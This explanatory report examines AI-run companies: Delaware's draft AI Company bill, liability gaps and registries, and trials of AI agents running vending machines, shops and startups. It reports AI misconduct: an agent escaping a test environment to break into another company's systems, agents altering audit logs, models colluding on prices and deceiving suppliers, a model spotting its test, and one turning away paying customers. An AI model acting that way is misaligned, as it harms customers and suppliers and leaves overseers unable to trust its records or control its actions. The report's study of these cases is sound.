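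The reasoning, as summarised in Jotwell, a journal where legal scholars review one another's work, is that a powerful technology goes through invention, innovation and diffusion. Building a better language model is invention, turning it into a legal research tool is innovation, and getting law firms to use the tool is diffusion. A new model can appear in months, but diffusion depends on people changing how they work. In a 2026 Persuasion interview, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan said there were so many bottlenecks between better AI and its economic effects that those effects would take decades.

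In July 2026, Narayanan restated the thesis in *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026), arguing that it holds "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", such as AI that repeatedly improves itself. He takes that possibility seriously, but he does not believe any single laboratory achievement would suddenly put everyone out of work.

The argument is persuasive for existing companies, which have staff to retrain and old systems to replace. A business that starts with an AI manager has neither, so it avoids much of the delay. Regulators could also struggle long before automated firms became common. The United Kingdom has roughly five million registered companies, so 100,000 automated ones would be only about 2% of the total, but a very large number to investigate.

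Surveys of financial firms suggest that interest in AI agents is growing quickly, but their independent use is harder to measure. In late 2024, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority found that more than half of financial firms' uses of AI involved some automated decision-making, but very few were fully autonomous. Less than 18 months later, the accounting firm KPMG found that 47% of financial institutions were testing AI agents. The two surveys asked different questions, and testing an agent is very different from letting it run a business.

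American regulators have not used the time well so far. Better Markets reports that in April 2026 the banking agencies revised their guidance on managing model risk for the first time in 15 years, but left out AI agents because the technology was changing too fast. The agencies promised to ask for information on AI agents later.

Davis is more worried than Narayanan about where companies are heading, but he too thinks governments can act. Starting a business takes money, labour, supplies, a way to reach customers and a legal entity, and he points out that national governments largely make the rules of the markets where founders get these. A government could, for example, require companies to name their owners and directors, and bar non-human entities from owning businesses. It could also define employment more broadly, or use competition and consumer law to limit personalised prices.

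Several of these measures would need new legislation, so Davis is really arguing that governments have enough power, a weaker claim than that existing law is enough. He also quotes LoPucki on rivalry between jurisdictions but does not explain how a disclosure law would overcome it. One of his examples suggests that governments may be slow to use the power they have. People once laughed when he speculated that a retailer might make workers bid against one another for shifts, with the lowest bidder winning, but American nurses now bid for hospital shifts this way through apps.

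### Where the argument runs out

Suppose the record of who owned the shop disappeared and the agent kept trading, as in Fagan's example of the ownerless newsletter. The customer would have no shareholder to pursue, and no company to sue if nobody had ever formed one. The heater's manufacturer would still be liable, if she could find it. The developer of a general-purpose model probably would not be, on the taskforce's reasoning. Attributing an AI system's acts to a person works only if someone was sufficiently involved in them.

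It is harder to collect money from an owner abroad than to hold that owner liable. An English court can give judgment against a foreign company, but the customer gets her money only if the company has assets in England or a foreign court enforces the judgment. If she ordered the heater directly from overseas, she may also have no importer to sue under the 1987 Act.

Foreign law may also be less settled. Vos (2026) noted in *John Lehane Memorial Lecture* that American courts disagree on whether the constitutional right to free speech protects AI producers from claims, and that the Supreme Court has not decided the question. The European Commission withdrew its proposed AI liability law in 2025. The EU now relies on a revised product liability directive that covers software, and Vos expects disputes over which digital services count as products.

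Harm that no one could have foreseen may go uncompensated even if the owner is rich and lives in the same city. If the shop sold an app for controlling heaters instead of the heater itself, the English rules on defective products would probably not apply, because they cover software mainly when it is part of a physical product. The customer would have to prove negligence, and she would fail if no reasonable person could have expected the app to cause the fire in the way it did. In the taskforce's words, quoted by Freshfields, "the risk of harm lies where it falls", so she would bear the loss. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, is reviewing whether to change this.

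According to A&O Shearman, the taskforce accepts that groups of agents can behave unpredictably, and that courts may struggle to hold AI providers liable at high levels of autonomy unless the law develops. More kinds of accident become foreseeable with experience. Penningtons Manches Cooper's *AI liability enters the real world* describes an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, in which an agent got out of a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, without any human telling it to. A developer whose agent did the same today could hardly call it unforeseeable, but that does not help the first victims of a new kind of accident.

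A legislature can close a gap in liability by deciding in advance who is responsible for what a machine does. The think tank Interface cites Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 as an example. Under the Act, when a car is driving itself, the person in the driver's seat is not criminally liable for how it drives, and responsibility passes to the manufacturer or software developer. Parliament has not made an equivalent rule for companies run by AI.

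## The case for giving automated firms a legal form of their own

The police can trace a self-driving car to its owner by its number plate, but an AI agent that trades online has no similar identifier. People who want a legal form for automated firms think lawmakers should fix this first, because a court cannot decide who is liable until it knows which firm acted and where to send the legal papers.

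### Registering AI agents

The broadest version of the argument covers all AI agents, not only those that run companies. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, argues that governments have concentrated on what the rules for AI should be and neglected the institutions that make rules work. Registration is one of the oldest such institutions. States recorded surnames and plots of land to collect tax, and they now register cars, pesticides and doctors. Registration also provides a penalty, because doctors who break the rules can lose it.

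Hadfield asks who is legally the buyer when an agent signs a contract with a supplier. Even if it is the user who deployed the agent, a supplier with an unpaid invoice may be unable to identify that user. The agents on sale in mid-2025 avoided this problem because users had to enter their own names and card details for each purchase, but developers want to remove that step.

Company law already lets people sue a company without finding its shareholders, by looking up its official address and sending the papers there. Hadfield proposes a similar public register for AI agents, which could support either of two liability rules. If a legislature held the user or developer liable for an agent's actions, each entry would name that person or company. If it made agents legal persons, able to own property and to sue and be sued, each entry would record the agent's own assets, and the agent would need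 money or insurance to meet claims. Hadfield thinks there is a reasonable chance that the law will end up treating agents as legal persons, because tracing every transaction back to a human is expensive.

The agents' trading partners would do much of the enforcement. A bank faces penalties if it opens an account for a business without checking that it is registered, and Hadfield would place a similar duty on those who deal with agents. Officials could then cut off most of an agent's income by revoking its registration, since no law-abiding business would trade with it.

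This would help regulators find automated firms and stop them quickly, without requiring an inspector for every firm. But it depends on the people and businesses that deal with a firm checking the register. A bank's software can do this at every transaction, but a shopper buying a heater probably won't. An online shop also looks the same whether a person or an agent answers the emails, so a person acting as a front could pass off the agent's orders as their own. Registration would work best for agents that need a bank or another careful business partner.

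Hadfield does not accept that AI is a "normal technology" that ordinary legal methods can handle. She doubts that governments can keep up with the technical detail. She and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, have proposed "regulatory markets". A government would set the outcome it wanted, such as a maximum accident rate, and license competing private firms to work out how AI companies should achieve it.

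### Delaware's proposal

Delaware's Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC) would be voluntary and would cover only agents that manage a company. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez base their case for it on a 2023 essay in *Science*, co-written by Nay, which argued that nothing in the law of several states clearly stops an AI agent from running a company with no human in charge. They expect any attempt at a ban to fail. They also note that the public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose, was controversial at first and later became common. However, a court can question or imprison the people who manage a public benefit corporation, which it cannot do to an AI agent.

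The draft bill of 2 June 2026 sets out rules for a trial, called the regulatory sandbox, and for the companies that take part in it. Press accounts differ from the bill's text in several places.

#### Owner and manager

The Delaware General Assembly's draft defines an AI agent as software that perceives its environment, makes autonomous decisions and acts on "specific, predetermined goals" without routine human supervision. The owner designates one such agent as the company's manager. Under the draft, the company has the power to own assets and file lawsuits, although WHYY attributes those powers to the agent.

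The draft does make the manager a legal agent of the company, so an AIC would answer for its software much as an employer answers for its staff.

Under the draft, an AIC has a single owner, called its member, which cannot be another AIC. Indirect ownership of one AIC by another still looks possible, because the member can be an ordinary Delaware LLC and the draft does not prohibit an AIC from owning that LLC.

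The rules for AICs allow a member to be a human or a company, as Fasken reports, but the rules for the trial admit only entities formed under Delaware law and exclude individuals from the definition of "entity". A founder who wanted to take part would therefore first need to form another company to own the AIC.

An AIC dissolves if it loses its member, so the draft does not allow ownerless firms, although dissolving a company does not switch off its software. Each AIC must also keep a registered agent with a staffed office in Delaware, who holds contact details for a human representative of the owner.

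#### Capital

An AIC is "adequately capitalized" if it passes five tests:

1. It can continue as a going concern.
2. It has enough capital for the businesses it is in.
3. It can pay its debts as they fall due.
4. Its total assets exceed its total liabilities, including possible future ones, plus a minimum amount.
5. Its cash and near-cash at least equal that minimum amount.

Delaware's Secretary of State would set the minimum, and the draft gives no figure. The owner must put in enough cash at the start and add more whenever the AIC falls short. The AIC may not pay profits to its owner if the payment would make it fail the tests.

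#### Knowledge and intention

The draft also addresses deceit and other claims that depend on what the defendant knew or intended. Under § 81-103, a court would presume that the agent and the AIC know any fact the agent holds or "can derive from" its structure, abilities and training. The court would also presume that the agent intended its acts and any consequences an ordinarily prudent person would foresee.

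The presumption about knowledge could reach very far, because an agent trained on much of the internet might be able to derive almost any published fact. An AIC could therefore count as knowing about an obscure product recall that a human manager would have missed. A party can normally rebut a presumption, but the draft does not explain how an AIC could do so. Fasken also thinks the presumption's practical effect is uncertain. Neither presumption extends to the owner, so they help a claimant win against the AIC but not recover money from anyone richer.

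#### Records and disclosure

The agent must record and sign every action it takes. The owner must keep all business records of the test for at least two years after it ends, and officials can inspect them on request. Fasken also describes limits coded into the agent and a check before each activity. State representative Krista Griffith mentioned a lawyer's review of the logs, according to Delaware Public Media's *Congressional oversight committee questions Delaware's work on Artificial Intelligence Companies*. The June draft requires none of these.

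The state could see the records, but they would be mostly hidden from the public because the bill would exempt many of them from Delaware's freedom of information law (Quinn, 2026, *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*). Officials could share the records with other agencies, including federal and foreign regulators.

Before it deals with a business partner, an AIC must disclose these facts:

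- the name and contact details of its owner, and its registration number;
- the protection from liability that the law gives it and its owner;
- the date when the test will end, and the fact that Delaware does not endorse it;
- where to complain.

A partner that goes ahead with a transaction accepts that only the Court of Chancery, Delaware's specialist business court, can hear disputes about it. Partners must also be entities, so the online shop from the earlier examples could not sell heaters to individual customers during the trial.

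#### Starting and stopping

The trial would begin within six months of the bill becoming law and last 30 months. Each test could run for up to 24 months. WHYY reports that organisations would have 30 months to apply, but the draft lets the committee in charge close applications earlier. The law would expire after 36 months unless the legislature extended it.

If the bill passed in mid-2027, it would expire in mid-2030. There are unlikely to be many AICs by then. Each would owe $1,000 a year in tax, so Byrnes's entrepreneur with 100,000 businesses would owe $100 million a year. Each new idea would also need a separate application. In the near term the trial would mainly produce information, and the committee's final report might not appear until after the law had expired.

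The committee has ten voting members, including the Secretary of State, the Attorney General and the state's Chief Justice. It normally has 30 days to decide on an application. It can exempt an applicant from particular state rules if the agency responsible for each one agrees, but it cannot grant exemptions from criminal or consumer protection law. Patrick Callahan, who chairs the subcommittee behind the proposal, told Spotlight Delaware that he could not predict which exemptions applicants would want.

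Under the draft, officials could stop an AIC without waiting for a court. The Secretary of State, or someone the Secretary appoints, could suspend a test immediately and order the AIC to dissolve, given reasonable grounds to believe that its owner was breaking the law or about to harm Delaware's residents. Officials could also ask the Court of Chancery to dissolve an AIC, as Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez write, and so could creditors. Each applicant would have to swear that it is technically able to shut its agent down.

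An owner could appeal only to the committee, which the Secretary of State chairs, and no court could review the committee's ruling under the state's administrative law. Courts could not review decisions to admit a company either, so residents who thought the committee had admitted a dangerous company could not challenge the decision.

### A fire that costs ten times the company's assets

The draft's protection for owners matters most when an AIC causes more harm than it can pay for. Suppose the minimum capital is $100,000, and an AIC that sells heaters to businesses has $120,000 in cash and no debts. It sells faulty heaters to a hotel. They start a fire that injures a guest and causes $1.2 million of harm in total, ten times the AIC's assets.

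The AIC pays first. Its $120,000 covers a tenth of the harm and leaves $1,080,000 unpaid.

The hotel and the guest then try the owner. Under § 81-303, the owner has the same basic protection as an LLC's owner. If the AIC had adequate capital when it sold the heaters, the claimants also cannot win merely by arguing that it was the owner's instrument or acted as the owner's agent. They have three ways around this:

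- **Too little capital.** The claimants could argue that $120,000 was never enough for a business that sells heaters to hotels, so the AIC failed the second test from the start.
- **Fraud or lawbreaking.** The owner is liable after using the AIC for fraud or a "willful violation of law". Press summaries make this exception sound narrow, but the draft's definition of "willful" includes cases where the person should have known that the law prohibited such conduct.
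- **Business outside the stated purpose.** The owner is liable for allowing the AIC to do business that the owner knew, or should have known, was outside the purpose stated in its founding document.

The owner's duty to add capital may matter more than any of these. The fire leaves the AIC with liabilities of $1.2 million. To pass the fourth test again, it needs assets of more than $1.3 million, so the owner must add over $1.18 million. Creditors can enforce that duty under § 81-403. On a literal reading, the hotel and the guest could recover everything if the owner had the money.

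That reading is hard to reconcile with the bill's purpose. Its main drafter, the lawyer John Mark Zeberkiewicz, told Spotlight Delaware that companies would join the trial to test an autonomous business with a liability shield. The owner would point to § 81-303, which excludes liability "by way of contribution or otherwise" for someone who is merely the member. The claimants would answer that the duty to add capital is a separate obligation. The owner might also dissolve the AIC straight after the fire and argue that the duty had ended. The draft does not settle either question, although 90% of the loss depends on the answers.

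Even if the claimants are right about the duty, they can collect only what the owner has. During the trial, the owner must be an entity such as an LLC, whose owners have limited liability. An applicant must prove that it is adequately capitalised when it applies, but the draft does not clearly require it to remain so. If the owner is an LLC with $50,000 left, the claimants may get only $50,000 more.

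An ordinary LLC could run the same business with far less capital, because Delaware sets no minimum for LLCs. The LLC's owner isn't legally required to add more after a fire unless they have agreed to.

| Who might pay for $1.2 million of harm | AIC under the draft | Ordinary LLC |
|---|---|---|
| The company | $120,000 | Whatever it has, perhaps almost nothing |
| The owner, through a duty to add capital | Over $1.18 million on the claimants' reading, nothing on the owner's | Nothing, unless the owner agreed to add money |
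| The owner, for personal wrongdoing | Yes, if the claimants prove it | Yes, if the claimants prove it |
| The owner, because a court disregards the company | Harder if the AIC had adequate capital | Rare, but possible |

Claimants would usually do better against the AIC than against an LLC with very little money. They could do worse if the AIC had just enough capital, its owner was rich, and a court would have held the owner of an ordinary LLC personally liable. Fasken ask whether Delaware should also require insurance or a guarantee from the parent company. The draft requires neither, but either could cover much of the missing $1,080,000, depending on its limits.

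### The dispute over the bill

David Hoffman, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, called the idea "a solution in search of a problem", WHYY reports. Callahan answers that agents are already doing business and that nobody is clearly accountable when things go wrong. His example is the investment bank Morgan Stanley, which he said was giving AI agents access to stock trading platforms. This is a poor example, because a court would have little trouble identifying Morgan Stanley or making it pay. A shop with an anonymous owner would be a better one, but that owner has little reason to apply for a supervised trial.

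Other critics focus on the liability shield. Andrew Baker, a law professor at the University of California, expects it to be "overly generous" and sees no good policy reason for it, according to TechRadar. Frank Burns, a Democratic state representative in Delaware, told Delaware Public Media that the shield would encourage companies to use riskier models. Patibanda-Sanchez denies that the aim is to shield anyone and says Delaware wants to define exactly where liability falls. Zeberkiewicz compares the protection to that of any LLC.

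These replies are only partly convincing. The draft makes the AIC clearly responsible for what its agent does, but it leaves open who pays once the AIC's money runs out. And if the protection were no better than an LLC's, companies would have little reason to accept the extra cost and supervision. An AIC does offer its owner more certainty about some claims and possible exemptions from state rules. Burns's concern is therefore reasonable, especially if the Secretary of State sets the minimum capital low.

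Christopher Bruner, a law professor at the University of Georgia, sees no overall plan for dealing with the harm that AI-run companies could cause. He hopes officials would keep hazardous businesses out of the trial, but says the proposal doesn't guarantee it. The only lawful business the draft excludes is banking. Griffith says her subcommittee spent a lot of time on protecting residents, and points out that AICs in the trial would not deal with the general public. That limit would protect customers, but not third parties such as the hotel's guest.

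The AIC's records may also be unreliable. Fasken cite recent incidents in which AI agents ignored instructions and manipulated audit logs, and ask how anyone could verify that an agent was complying if it could alter the evidence. In a background paper obtained by WHYY, executives at Norm Ai accept that agents' behaviour may not be fully predictable.

Callahan replies that critics are confusing two kinds of sandbox. The incidents involved technical sandboxes, which are sealed computing environments, whereas Delaware is proposing a set of legal rules. He compares the two to a firewall and a fire code, and says nobody abandons the fire code when a fire gets through a wall. The distinction is correct, but it does not answer the objection about records. Unlike a fire inspector, who can look at the building, an inspector of AICs would depend heavily on logs written by the agent. Copies held by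 banks and suppliers would help, but the draft does not require officials to compare them with the agent's logs.

Fasken also reports the critics' point that people in business fear other consequences besides fines. Managers who break the law may lose their jobs and reputations or go to prison, and an AI agent faces none of these consequences. The owner still faces them, but only for what the owner personally did or knew.

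#### The letter from Congress

James Comer, the Republican chair of the House oversight committee, requested documents from Delaware's governor, Matt Meyer, on 26 October, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). He asked for records going back to January 2025, including officials' internal AI chat logs, by 9 November. He also warned of "regulatory capture", in which hidden interests use state rules to keep out competitors.

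Critics have reason to ask about conflicts of interest. Patibanda-Sanchez, who as Secretary of State would set the minimum capital and chair the committee, told a state commission that a new type of company would be a "huge benefit" to Delaware's revenues. Taxes and fees from companies already provide about a third of those revenues, according to Spotlight Delaware. Delaware Public Media found that the state had paid Norm Ai, Nay's company, $10,000 for consulting in September. That is a small sum, and none of this proves that anyone acted improperly.

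Meyer questioned why a congressman from Kentucky was writing to him days before an election and said he would wait for the "political winds" to die down. No reply to Comer's request appears in news reports up to early December. *House Democrat warns 13 Trump allies to save their records* (Sprunt, 2026) names the Democrat Robert Garcia as the committee's incoming chair, so Comer's time in charge is ending.

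Support within Delaware is uncertain too. Stephanie Hansen, a Democratic state senator who had welcomed the sandbox in 2025, told WHYY that reports of agents escaping from test environments gave her "a lot of pause". Griffith said in late October that the state's AI Commission still had questions about the draft and had not yet sent it to the governor or the legislature. Fasken expects the matter to come up when the legislature returns in January 2027. The bill needs a three-fifths majority in both houses because it imposes a tax.

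A bigger limitation is that nobody has to form an AIC. Owners who accept capital requirements, inspections and a public filing are the ones regulators could probably have found anyway. Someone who wants to hide can still use a human front and an ordinary LLC. The trial therefore cannot show whether a legal form would stop automated firms from moving offshore, as Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez predict. It could test whether the records are reliable and whether officials can shut an agent down in practice. Hadfield's compulsory register would cover more firms if banks and other businesses enforced it.

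### States that deny AI legal personhood

Some American states have instead declared that an AI system cannot be a legal person. Idaho enacted such a law in 2022 and Utah in 2024. Public Radio Tulsa's *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status* (2026) also lists Washington, South Carolina and Missouri among the states that have passed or considered similar measures.

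Cody Maynard, who sponsored the Oklahoma bill, says AI should have no more rights than a hammer. He wants to prevent companies from blaming AI for accidents, such as a crash involving a self-driving car. In Kentucky, state representative Adrielle Camuel has a similar aim. Her proposal would confirm that AI is not a person and that nobody can use it to avoid criminal liability (James, 2026, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*).

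The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* goes much further. It would bar AI systems from owning property and from serving as an officer, director or manager of any company, and would void any such appointment. The owner or user who directed or employed the AI would be responsible for harm, and owners would have to supervise any system that could affect people's welfare, property or safety.

The bill is unlikely to become law soon. The Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 469* page lists three committee hearings, the last on 13 November 2025, where the technology industry group TechNet opposed it. A year later, Trau (2026) reported in *Ohio likely won't pass AI regulations before year ends* that legislators would probably miss their December deadline for passing AI rules. Bills lapse if they have not passed by the end of the two-year session, so supporters would need to reintroduce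 this one in 2027.

A law that only denies personhood to AI changes little for automated firms, because the legal person is the company, not the agent. For the same reason, such a law might not keep out a Delaware AIC. Ohio's ban on AI managers would conflict directly with the AIC, and an Ohio court would have to choose between the ban and the usual rule that a company's home state decides who may manage it.

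The hotel fire shows a further limit of the Ohio bill. If the seller were an ordinary LLC with a human front, the AI's "owner" could be the LLC itself, because the bill's definition includes corporations and other legal entities. To reach the person behind the LLC, the guest would have to prove something more, such as that this person had deliberately underfunded it to avoid paying damages. Delaware would instead require an AIC to have a minimum amount of money before it sold its first heater.

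## How well AI runs real businesses

The case that automated firms will outpace regulators depends first on whether AI agents can run ordinary businesses at a profit with little human help. They can't yet do this reliably. In a trial published in December 2026, three leading AI models each started five real businesses, and all 15 lost money. Agents have done better with office vending machines, and one system has more than doubled the revenue of a business that already had customers.

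### Simulated businesses

Much of the evidence comes from Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that tests AI models for their developers. Its first test, Vending-Bench, simulates a year of running a vending machine. An agent orders stock, sets prices and tries to make money.

When Andon launched the test in late 2024, every model failed. The best, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5, emailed the FBI about a financial cybercrime and declared its business metaphysically impossible, according to the French report *Andon Labs lance Pion, une plateforme permettant de gérer des entreprises*. By May 2025, Claude Opus 4 had beaten the human score that Andon used for comparison.

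Andon then made a harder version of the test, in which suppliers may try to cheat, deliveries fail and customers demand refunds. Each model starts with $500, and its score is its bank balance after the simulated year, averaged over five or six runs. The scores below come from Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* and *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026).

| Model family | Earlier model | Later model |
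|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Sol | GPT-5.6 Sol: $9,619 | GPT-6 Sol: $14,428 |
| xAI's Grok | Grok 4.6: $9,047 | Grok 4.7: $10,537 |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus | Opus 4.7: $10,937 | Opus 5: $11,182 |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus | Opus 5: $11,182 | Opus 5.5: $9,235 |

OpenAI's Sol improved by half in one generation, while Anthropic's Opus made no clear progress. The drop from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 may be chance, since Opus 5's average has a margin of error of about $2,100. Another OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, had the highest score in September 2026, at $15,515. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites Andon's estimate that a strong human strategy could reach about $63,000, though no one has achieved that score. The best model earned about a quarter of the estimated amount.

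Agents have also struggled in simulations of more complicated businesses. *Mini Amusement Parks (MAPs)* (Aroca-Ouellette, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues, 2025) compared AI agents with human experts at running a simulated theme park. Running it well requires learning how the park behaves from little experience, planning far ahead and deciding where to put things. The experts outscored the agents by a factor of 11.4 on the easy setting and 15.3 on the medium one. The agents used models from 2025, so the gap may have narrowed since.

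In CEO-Bench, an agent runs a simulated subscription software company for 500 days, starting with $1 million and no customers. The Decoder reports that only three models finished with more than $1 million.

Simulations can also underrate a model that recognises them. Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest generally available model, ranked only 12th on Vending-Bench 2 in November 2026. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) reports that it recognised the test and recalled details from the paper describing it. It treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a possible trap and a customer's complaint as an exam question. It also placed orders too small to earn wholesale prices. Andon now builds "digital clones" of its real businesses, which ZenML's *Real-World AI Agent Deployment and Long-Horizon Behavioral Evaluation* describes as simulations that branch off from a real situation.

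#### Cheating in the simulations

Some of the models made their money partly by cheating. In one trial, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran competing vending machines and could email one another under pseudonyms. They began to coordinate prices once they learned they would be rivals on the same street. GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). Competition law in most countries would forbid human shopkeepers from making such an agreement.

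Andon Labs tested three models in September and found that they did not collude, but all deceived suppliers. Opus 5.5 made up price histories, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok 4.7 adopted a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments. Anthropic had already used Andon's earlier findings to adjust the training of Claude Opus 4.8, which deceived less often, but this evidently did not prevent deception by the later Opus 5.5.

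Cheating may be less profitable in practice than in these simulations, because a simulated supplier can't complain to the police or stop answering emails. The results still matter to regulators because the agents cheated without being told to, so an honest owner who asked only for profit could end up with a firm that cheats.

### A vending machine in an office

In 2025, Anthropic and Andon moved from simulation to a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the first phase, in which Claude Sonnet 3.7, under the name Claudius, ran the shop for about a month and lost money. Employees persuaded it to sell them tungsten cubes at a substantial loss, and at one point it claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer.

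Andon's other agents did no better at first. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) called them "clearly not ready for managing businesses by themselves". None had made a meaningful profit, even though Andon's staff regularly stepped in. One agent took its happy hour too far by selling customers credits for later use at the happy-hour price, which amounted to borrowing from them on terrible terms.

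The second phase of Project Vend used Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5. Anthropic's follow-up report, *Project Vend* (December 2025), describes a much better business, with machines in San Francisco, New York and London. By the end, the business rarely had a week with a negative profit margin.

Better models were only part of the reason. Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item, keep records on its customers and take payment before ordering. Anthropic also required it to research the price and delivery date of a new product before quoting either. Prices and waiting times increased, but the quotes became realistic. Anthropic considered this requirement one of the most effective changes.

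Adding an AI manager helped much less. Anthropic made a second agent, "Seymour Cash", chief executive to make Claudius more disciplined. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and Cash approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Some nights the two agents chatted until morning about "eternal transcendence". Cash had many of the same blind spots as Claudius because both ran on the same model. A firm that uses one AI system to check another may therefore be less protected than it appears.

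Claudius still couldn't operate without people. It had no way to pay for anything, so a person had to approve each purchase, and people delivered the goods and stacked the shelves. People also had to step in when customers led it into mistakes. When an engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, both agents agreed, and another employee then pointed out that a 1958 American law bans such contracts. After an employee reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that employee as a security officer for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage.

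Journalists at the *Wall Street Journal* tested the system in their own newsroom, again with one agent running the shop and another acting as chief executive. Futurism reports that the business started with $1,000, bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ended in financial ruin. The trial is a good guide to how the system handles fraud, which any online shop will eventually face, but a poor guide to ordinary trading because the reporters were trying to break it.

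According to Andon, the leading models could run the machine in Anthropic's office at a profit by late 2025. The machine was still operating in 2026, and Andon had put others in the offices of OpenAI and xAI, according to Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store*. These offices are about the easiest locations a shop could have, because the customers work in the building, like the novelty and seldom need anything urgently.

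In April 2026, Anthropic ran another office experiment, a marketplace for second-hand goods. Claude negotiated on behalf of 69 employees and completed 186 deals worth about $4,000, with no human intervention. Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel, and the agents did much better in some than in others, but the employees could not tell the difference. Agents can handle simple bargaining, though a customer may not notice when an agent gets them a bad deal.

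### A shop and a café

Andon's next businesses had to pay rent and wages. For Andon Market in San Francisco, the company signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave an AI agent called Luna $100,000 and a company credit card. Luna runs on Claude and manages two human employees, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). The $100,000 would cover about 13 months of rent if Luna spent nothing on stock or staff.

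The AI agent Luna controls the shop's bank account, purchasing, website and hiring. *On Running a Real Business*, a post written in Luna's name 13 days after the opening, reported growing revenue, deals with local artists and a new book club. Almost any shop's revenue grows in its first fortnight, and the post gave no profit figure. By September, a visiting SFGate reporter found no customers, nothing useful for sale and a business losing money fast, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

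The café in Stockholm had a similar start. Andon gave an agent called Mona a lease, a budget and full authority over operations. Mona ordered the coffee beans and filed the Swedish permits. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) reported success after two weeks. Distill Intelligence, a site that collects company news, lists sales of 44,000 kronor (roughly $5,000) before costs. But Mona first ran on Google's Gemini and lost $6,000 before Andon switched it to one of OpenAI's GPT models, ZenML reports.

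Both businesses lost money at first because of rent and wages. Andon says their management improved with newer models, but it describes the improvement qualitatively rather than with profit figures. Andon's founders say they opened the shop to learn what agents can and can't do, not to make money. An owner who needed the income might have chosen a cheaper street or closed the shop sooner.

The trials are stronger evidence that an agent can manage a workplace. The agents, Luna and Mona, hired or supervised the people who did the physical work, dealt with suppliers and kept two real premises open for months.

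### Fifteen businesses in 77 hours

In September 2026, Andon opened Pion, the system behind these businesses, to outside users through a waiting list. Pion gives agents email, a phone, bank accounts, web browsers and secure computers. Andon then used it for the trial that most closely matches the claim about automated firms, because the agents had to come up with a business as well as run it.

Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* reports the results for all 15 businesses. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon each started five, with $1,000 for each one. The businesses opened on 30 November and ran for 77 hours. Each had a US bank account, a debit card, a way to take payments and a website, and the agents could create further agents to help them. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, lists four main rules:

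- no unsolicited messages to potential customers;
- easy refunds;
- delivery within 24 hours;
- a product that customers could not get simply by asking a chatbot.

| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 |

Astra won by doing very little business. It spent $65 per business on advertising and read the delivery rule so strictly that it turned away paying customers, including one who wanted a Santa actor who was available in time. According to 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026), Andon said Astra had calculated that doing nothing was the most profitable strategy, and that this was due more to pessimism than to data.

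Fable was the only model that sold steadily. Its businesses included Rescheck Desk, which prepared energy reports that builders need for permits, and Same Day Funeral Programs, which printed orders of service. The funeral business had the highest revenue in the trial, $338 from two sales, but also the largest loss, $503, so it must have spent about $840.

Advertising was the main problem. All 12 sales came through Google Ads, and only 1.7% of the people who clicked on Fable's adverts bought something, compared with about 4% for a typical business run by people. At 4%, with the same advertising and prices, Fable's five businesses would have taken in about $1,640 against costs of about $1,710, nearly breaking even before the cost of making and delivering the extra orders.

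The published losses exclude the cost of running the AI models, which Andon did not disclose. Including it would put the businesses further from breaking even, at both 4% and 1.7%.

Three days is also very short. Many human founders would lose money over the same period, because they pay for a website and adverts before customers have heard of them. The trial had no human competitors, and it took place just before Christmas, which probably explains the Santa actors. It is reasonable evidence that these models can open a business and make real sales within days, but weak evidence about whether the businesses would have made money after six months.

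The results also cast doubt on how well the simulations predict real sales. GPT-6 Astra had the top score on Vending-Bench 2 in September, but its successor sold nothing to real customers. Fable, which came 12th in the simulation, made almost all the real sales. Running a vending machine that people already walk past seems to be a different skill from finding customers for a new product.

For now, starting many AI-run businesses would lose the owner money. The 15 businesses in the trial lost an average of $183 each in just over three days. If Byrnes's imagined entrepreneur started 100,000 like them, they would lose about $18 million in the same period. The entrepreneur could close the failures quickly and put more money into the successes, as investors in start-ups do, but none of the businesses in this trial succeeded.

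### Buying a business that already works

Skyfall AI, the company behind the theme park simulation, avoids having to find the first customers by buying businesses that already have them. In July 2026, it announced a plan to spend up to $1 million on a small software or e-commerce business and double that business's revenue within six months. By November, its network of agents, Steve-001, was running three small digital businesses. A human owner sets the direction and approves the most important decisions, so these firms fit the definition of an automated firm but are not fully autonomous.

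Stanciuc (2026), in *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired*, reports the early results:

- One business has increased its monthly revenue by 127.7%.
- Another is 3% below its level when Skyfall bought it.
- The third is too new to judge.

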